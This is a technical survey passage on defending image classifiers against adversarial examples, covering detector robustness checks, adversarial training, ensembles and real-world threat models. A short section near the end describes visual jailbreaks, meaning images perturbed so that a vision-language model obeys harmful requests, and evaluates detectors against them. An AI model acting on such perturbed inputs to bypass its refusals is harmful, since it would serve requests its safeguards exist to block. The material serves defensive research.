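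Li and Li tried the rule on 2,000 clean photographs and 2,000 DeepFool examples, setting the penalty for labelling an adversarial image at 10. When the penalty for refusing was low, the system refused every adversarial image but also many clean ones. Raising that penalty made it answer more clean images but also let some adversarial ones through. The system tended to refuse clean images the classifier was unsure about, which raised its accuracy on the remaining clean images.

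Filtering a flagged image and classifying it again avoids a refusal but can introduce new errors. Li and Li's mean filter recovered many labels after detection, but their test used only adversarial images. In the example above, more than 99% of flagged images are clean, so the result depends almost entirely on how well the classifier handles filtered clean images. One cautious policy is to return the label if filtering leaves it unchanged and otherwise send the image to a person. An attacker who knows this policy can try to make an image that keeps its false label after filtering.

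### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial example and labelling it correctly are closely linked tasks. Researchers have often assumed that detection is much easier.

A detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust.

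From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is at least as robust at distance ε/2 as the detector is at ε. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and an attacker changes it by at most ε/2. The search covers only images within ε/2 of the attacker's image, so they are all within ε of x. The detector labels every image it accepts within that distance "cat". The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it, so the classifier returns "cat".

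A number line shows why the distance halves. Suppose the clean cat is at 0 and ε is 4. The detector accepts everything up to 1 as a cat, rejects everything between 1 and 5, and accepts everything from 5 up as a dog. If the attacker moves the image to 2, the search covers 0 to 4 and finds only cats, but if the attacker moves it to 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and may find a dog.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one.

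Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. The detector's accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary.

Both constructions are impractical for an ordinary neural network, because nobody knows how to search the whole neighbourhood of an image efficiently, but they need no more training data than the original detector or classifier. Tramèr argues that today's robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. If Tramèr is right, we should be surprised by a detector that implies an extraordinarily robust classifier,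 even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

### Checking published detectors

To apply the theorem, a reader first turns the published rates into a robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error on clean images)

The reader then compares the result with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. The formula gives a conservative estimate because it subtracts an image twice if the image fails in two ways. It requires both error rates at the same threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough.

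At an L2 distance of 4.0, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, and the classifier had an error rate of 5%. This gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% and implies a classifier with the same accuracy at a distance of 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The same group's MNIST test allowed a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

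Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. The table shows some of these results, and its last column gives the best robust accuracy he had for comparison in 2022. A reader checking a new detector should use newer figures.

| Detector | Dataset | ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
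|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L-infinity) | 81% | 59% |
| Invariant checking | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (L-infinity) | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L-infinity) | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | 67% | 54% |
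| Variance of minor PCA coefficients | ImageNet | 10/255 (L-infinity) | 76% | 30% |

The last row is approximate because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their PCA detector on the smaller photographs of Tiny-ImageNet. Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that did not exceed the best classifier.

Tramèr accepts that the other 12 results could be correct, which would mean their designers had made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. He thinks this is unlikely because many of the detectors are simple statistical tests and most had never been tested against a strong adaptive attack. He treats a detection rate measured on a few fixed attacks as an estimate of the worst case, but some designers never claimed it was one. For their detectors, failing the check means only that the published rate does not apply to a fully informed attacker.

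Results for defences with mathematical proofs closely match the theorem. The best classifier with proven robustness that Tramèr cites had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, and a detector with proven robustness had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The theorem still allows a detector that matches the robustness of Tramèr's slow construction, runs fast enough for practical use, and covers up to twice the distance that the best classifiers cover. It also doesn't apply to attackers who don't know of the detector, or to adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small area completely. The proof requires that two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε, but a single patch that covers two small patches in opposite corners must be as large as the whole image.

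### The check applied to a recent detector

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) compares an image's features with the average features of each class in two ways. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, responds to small changes spread over many features. The other counts the features that differ by more than a set amount, so it responds to large changes in a few. The detector flags the image if the closest class under one measure differs from the closest class under the other.

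Li and Shoukry tested the detector on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. It flagged or mislabelled 260 of the clean images and accepted 1,114 of the attacked images with a wrong label. At most 1,374 images failed, so the detector was robust on at least 3,626, or 72.5%. This implies a classifier with 72.5% robust accuracy at 2/255. Tramèr's table gives 85% for that distance, so the claim passes.

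A later version of the detector, KoALA+, adds features that separate the classes further. Its published scores imply a robust accuracy of about 80% at the same limit, which is closer to the record but also passes.

The reader has to check how a paper defines its rates before using the formula. At 2/255, Li and Shoukry report a recall of 97% for KoALA+, but elsewhere they give a detection rate of 71% against PGD. The recall counts an attacked image as a success if the detector either flags it or labels it correctly, which matches Tramèr's definition. The detection rate counts only flagged images that the detector had accepted before the attack.

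Passing the check shows only that a claim is plausible, and there is a separate reason to doubt this one. Li and Shoukry report that their undefended network kept 32% accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255. That limit allows an L2 distortion of up to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, several times what the C and W attack typically needs, so a strong attack should have fooled an undefended network on nearly every image. The attacks were probably too weak, and the detector's true robust accuracy may be well below 72.5%.

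## Choosing a defence and putting it into service

Filters, PCA checks and activation detectors usually leave the classifier unchanged, whereas adversarial training fits it to adversarial examples generated during training. A defender should use adversarial training as the baseline for judging the other three.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much harm as possible within a limit ε:

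min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training this form in 2017. The inner maximum changes which weights training selects. Suppose a linear classifier scores the two-pixel image (1, 0.1), and a higher score means a larger margin for the correct label. Weights of (1, 0) give a score of 1 and weights of (1, 10) give 2, so ordinary training selects the second set. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the score can fall by 0.2 with the first set and by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 with the second. The worst-case scores are 0.8 and −0.2, so adversarial training selects the first set, which gives no weight to the faint second pixel.

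Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, they repeat three steps:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around each image.
2. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss.
3. Update the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Madry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so training took about eight times as much computation as usual. Classifying an image afterwards takes no extra computation.

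RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such classifiers with AutoAttack. The table shows the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of late 2020, for perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| One-step adversarial training, smaller network | 83.3% | 43.2% |
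| Best entry without extra training data | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Best entry with extra training data | 91.1% | 65.9% |

The last two entries use the same network design, so the extra data probably added about nine points of accuracy under attack and six on clean images. That fits Tramèr's view that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 results at this limit had passed 73% under attack, with about 94% on clean images. The best ImageNet results were around 60% under attack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, with just under 80% on clean images.

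The other families of defence do worse on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation limit. Diffusion purification kept about 47% accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack. Yun and colleagues' layer-agreement detector, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, withstood an informed attack on less than a quarter of images.

A defender should not compare a purifier's AutoAttack result with the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench can rely on a fixed set of attacks only because it excludes defences that act at random, run a search for each image or have mostly zero gradients. These rules exclude most purifiers and rounding filters.

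Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A classifier trained on small L-infinity perturbations may still fail on a bright sticker, a rotation or a larger perturbation.

Filters can also go inside an adversarially trained network. In 2018 Xie and colleagues added denoising blocks between the layers of an ImageNet classifier. Each block smooths a layer's activations, for example with a mean or median filter, passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it to the original activations. Against targeted PGD at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the network kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 42.6% after 2,000. The filters added little, since adversarial training without the blocks came within about four points of both figures.

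### What each defence needs and costs

| Defence | What the defender must have | Extra work for each image | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 mean filter | The pixels | Under 0.1% of Inception v3's own work | Lost detail |
| Comparing labels before and after a filter | The pixels and the labels | One more classification | About 9% false alarms on ImageNet in Liang and colleagues' test |
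| PCA check on pixels | The pixels | Under 2 million multiplications on CIFAR-10 | False alarms at the chosen rate |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | The activations | About 1 million multiplications for 1,000 activations | False alarms at the chosen rate |
| Nearest-neighbour search, one layer | The activations and the training set | About 1.3 billion multiplications on ImageNet | False alarms at the chosen rate |
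| Adversarial training | The weights and the training set | None | Several points of accuracy |

#### A classifier that cannot be retrained

A company that licenses a classifier as a sealed program sees only its inputs and outputs. It can put a filter or a PCA check in front of the classifier, or compare labels before and after filtering, but it cannot use an activation detector. If the company can read the weights but not change them, a Mahalanobis check on one layer takes little computation and does not change the labels. Denoised smoothing can add a proof of robustness to very small L2 changes, but it requires many classifications per image.

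The company can also train a second, robust classifier to check the first. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which works this way, caught 43% of the CIFAR-10 examples that fooled the first classifier, even though the attacker had adapted them to evade the verifier.

#### A device with little computing power

Most devices can run a small filter or a single distance check, but not diffusion purification or a large neighbour search. Adversarial training suits these devices because the extra computation happens while the network is being trained.

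In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) propose a detector for microcontrollers that run a sealed classifier. The detector measures the chip's power consumption, which varies with the values the network computes. The defender puts a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it during the last layer. For each class, the defender makes recordings for about 100 clean images, picks one as a template and correlates the rest with it. The detector flags a new image if its recording's correlation with the template for the predicted class differs too much from the clean images' correlations.

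In tests on two chips and three small networks (two for images, one for speech), the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms across 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs. Running the detector on the same chip as the network increased the time per classification from about 1 millisecond to 2.6. Sending the recording to a second chip brought the total to an estimated 13 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one. The device can hold back the label until the check finishes, or act on it at once, in which case an alarm may come too late.

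A defender who builds this detector should correct the printed formula, which divides the gap between the new correlation and the clean average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n clean correlations. To test one new measurement, the divisor should be s·√(1 + 1/n). With n = 100, the printed formula gives a score of 5 to a clean image only half a standard deviation from the average. That is enough for an alarm at Paul and Zuzak's threshold of p = 10⁻⁵, and about 64% of clean images would cause one. The corrected divisor puts the threshold at about 4.7 standard deviations, which fits the absence of false alarms much better.

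The test against an informed attacker was weak because the attacker didn't try to produce a normal power recording. The attacker only made the perturbation fainter until the alarm stopped, then checked whether the label was still wrong. In all 500 trials, the label was correct by then. Someone with the network's weights could alter an image until the values entering the last layer match those of a clean image from the target class, which should make the recording look normal too. The detector also needs recalibrating for each type of chip, after changes to the model and as the hardware ages.

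#### An attacker limited to queries or transferred examples

Filters and detectors are most useful against an attacker who cannot compute their gradients. Blurring corrects most low-confidence examples and forces such an attacker to use stronger perturbations. A PCA check adds less certain protection because its results on photographs depend heavily on the strength of the perturbation. Activation detectors have the best results here, though high-confidence examples have defeated some of them.

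Counting a detector's alarms per account can expose an attacker who searches for adversarial examples by querying the system, even when the detector is too weak to judge single images. Suppose the detector catches only 20% of the images sent during the search and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries sets off about 200 alarms, while an honest user who uploads 1,000 photographs sets off about ten. Counting works less well if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts or builds the examples on another network and submits only the finished ones.

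#### An attacker who has the full model

Mean filters and PCA checks add little or no protection against this attacker, and activation detectors add only a little. The defender should start with adversarial training, or with randomized smoothing if having a proof of robustness matters more than the size of the perturbation it covers.

A detector can go in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but it may add little robustness. In the test by Yun and colleagues, most of the combined robustness probably came from the classifier.

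### Combining weak defences

Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that an attacker can fool any one narrow measure but perhaps not several good ones at once, because each detector would force the attacker to make the perturbation more conspicuous. Their evidence came from a detector that measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform. When they required adversarial CIFAR-10 images to score within one standard deviation of the clean average, the mean L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to 1.38 and the attack succeeded on 83% of images. It succeeded on 63% when the limit was half a standard deviation and on 70% when it was a quarter. The success rate should not rise when the limit is tightened, so the search was erratic and the distortion figures may be too high.

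In 2017, He and colleagues tested a combination of three detectors: Gong and colleagues' network on pixels, Metzen and colleagues' network on a hidden layer, and Feinman and colleagues' kernel density. The combination flagged an image if any of them did. The attacker put the highest of the three detector scores into the function G, which joins a classifier and a detector, and ran the usual optimisation attack. The mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than one brightness level per pixel value.

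He and colleagues suspected that this was easy because examples that fool one detector often fool the others. They tested this by attacking each detector alone:

| Examples made to evade | Also evaded Gong | Also evaded Metzen | Also evaded Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

An attacker who optimised against all three detectors still succeeded with little distortion. The transfer of adversarial examples between detectors explains only part of this result. Kernel density added almost nothing to the other two detectors, but the networks of Gong and Metzen each caught about half of the examples made to fool the other, so those two were not redundant.

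Geometry suggests why. Suppose fooling the classifier takes a change of 0.11, and evading each detector takes a further 0.08 in a direction at right angles to all the others. With three detectors, the total change is √(0.11² + 3 × 0.08²) = 0.18, rather than the 0.35 you would get by adding the changes directly. With twelve, it would be only 0.30, but running them would take four times as much computation as running three. Real detectors won't fit this model exactly, and evading them would take a larger change if their requirements conflicted. But adding independent weak detectors takes a lot of computation for the extra distortion it forces.

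Combining detectors also raises the false alarm rate. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of clean images together flag 14%, so each needs a stricter threshold and will miss more attacks.

Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of classifiers did somewhat better. It combined a general MNIST classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits that attacks tend to confuse or on the remaining digits. Disagreement between the classifiers lowered the ensemble's confidence, which could reveal an attack. He et al. added up the losses of all the classifiers that recognised the target digit, and made them all agree on the wrong label for every image. The mean distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. The ensemble was weakest on the mistakes it was designed to catch, with a mean distortion of only 1.86 when the target was a digit that attacks often confuse with the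 original.

Later ensembles use more members. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images changed by a different transformation, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. It argues that no two or three transformations work against every attack, but that a large and varied set can stop the attacks that a few would miss. This may help against fixed attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can average the gradients of all the members, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 included ensembles. A defender who combines defences should therefore report the distortion needed to beat the whole set and that needed to beat its strongest member.

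### Images sent to vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images along with text, which gives attackers a new use for perturbations. A visual jailbreak is an image altered so that the model obeys a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers tested filters and detectors on such models in 2025 and 2026, but mostly not against strong attackers who knew the defence.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from each image and gives them to a small classifier with at most 30,000 parameters. Nine describe how the image's energy divides between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two cover edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a set of normal ones. The detector doesn't need access to the internals of the model it protects, so it also suits models whose internals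 are unavailable.

The visual jailbreak experiment used 500 clean ImageNet photographs and 500 altered ones at each strength, with a fifth of the images held back for testing. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| L-infinity limit | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.8% |
| 32/255 | 92.4% |
| 64/255 | 94.8% |
| No limit | 98.2% |

The faintest attack is the hardest to detect, and a careful attacker would choose it. Accuracy of 86.8% on a balanced test means that the rates of false alarms and missed attacks average about 13%. A false alarm rate near that level would produce too many false alarms for a busy service to handle.

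When the detector was trained on PGD attacks against ordinary classifiers and tested on C and W attacks, its AUROC was 99.8% but its accuracy was only 91.6%. Its scores still separated adversarial images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from PGD was in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues report no attack designed to evade the detector. Many of the 51 statistics change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker could add them to the loss or train a smooth substitute for the small classifier.

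Filters did badly in the one test with an informed attacker. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, AI shopping agents defended with light noise and JPEG compression had little accuracy.

### Attacks in practice

How much protection a system needs also depends on who is likely to attack it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

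They also obtained data from a security company that detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old evasion tricks. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues also cite real phishing pages that evade machine-learning detectors. So attackers do alter inputs to fool classifiers, even if nobody has caught them using gradients.

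For a real attacker, time may matter more than queries or distortion. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that none of the 88 adversarial machine-learning papers they reviewed counted human effort.

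Real systems also use other checks alongside the classifier. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and the system delays its response, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

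Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed claimed real-world cases and found that some would not have served a real attacker's goals and that academics had carried out others without malice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) concludes that research on AI security does not reflect practical settings, partly because attackers rarely have the training data that papers assume they have.

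*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences for network intrusion detectors take a lot of resources for little benefit. Its reasons apply only partly to images, because network data must obey strict rules that limit what an attacker can change, whereas someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel.

Masking gradients does not stop an attacker who searches without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

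The absence of recorded incidents is also weak evidence, because a victim may never notice a faint perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. In *AutoAdvExBench*, language models attacked published defences for a few dollars each, so an attacker may no longer need an expert.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient to attacks on a model in use: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network's label cannot change as long as changes to the input stay within a set limit. The list does not include fixed filters, PCA checks or activation detectors. NIST also warns that the three listed defences reduce accuracy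 or require more computation.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, lists a wider range of defences, including preprocessing inputs to undo perturbations, detecting adversarial inputs, using ensembles, limiting queries, and hardening the model through adversarial training or distillation. It does not rank them by strength, and Carlini and Wagner had broken one of them, defensive distillation, by 2016. A defender can use ATLAS to find options, but a defence's inclusion is not evidence that it withstands an informed attacker.
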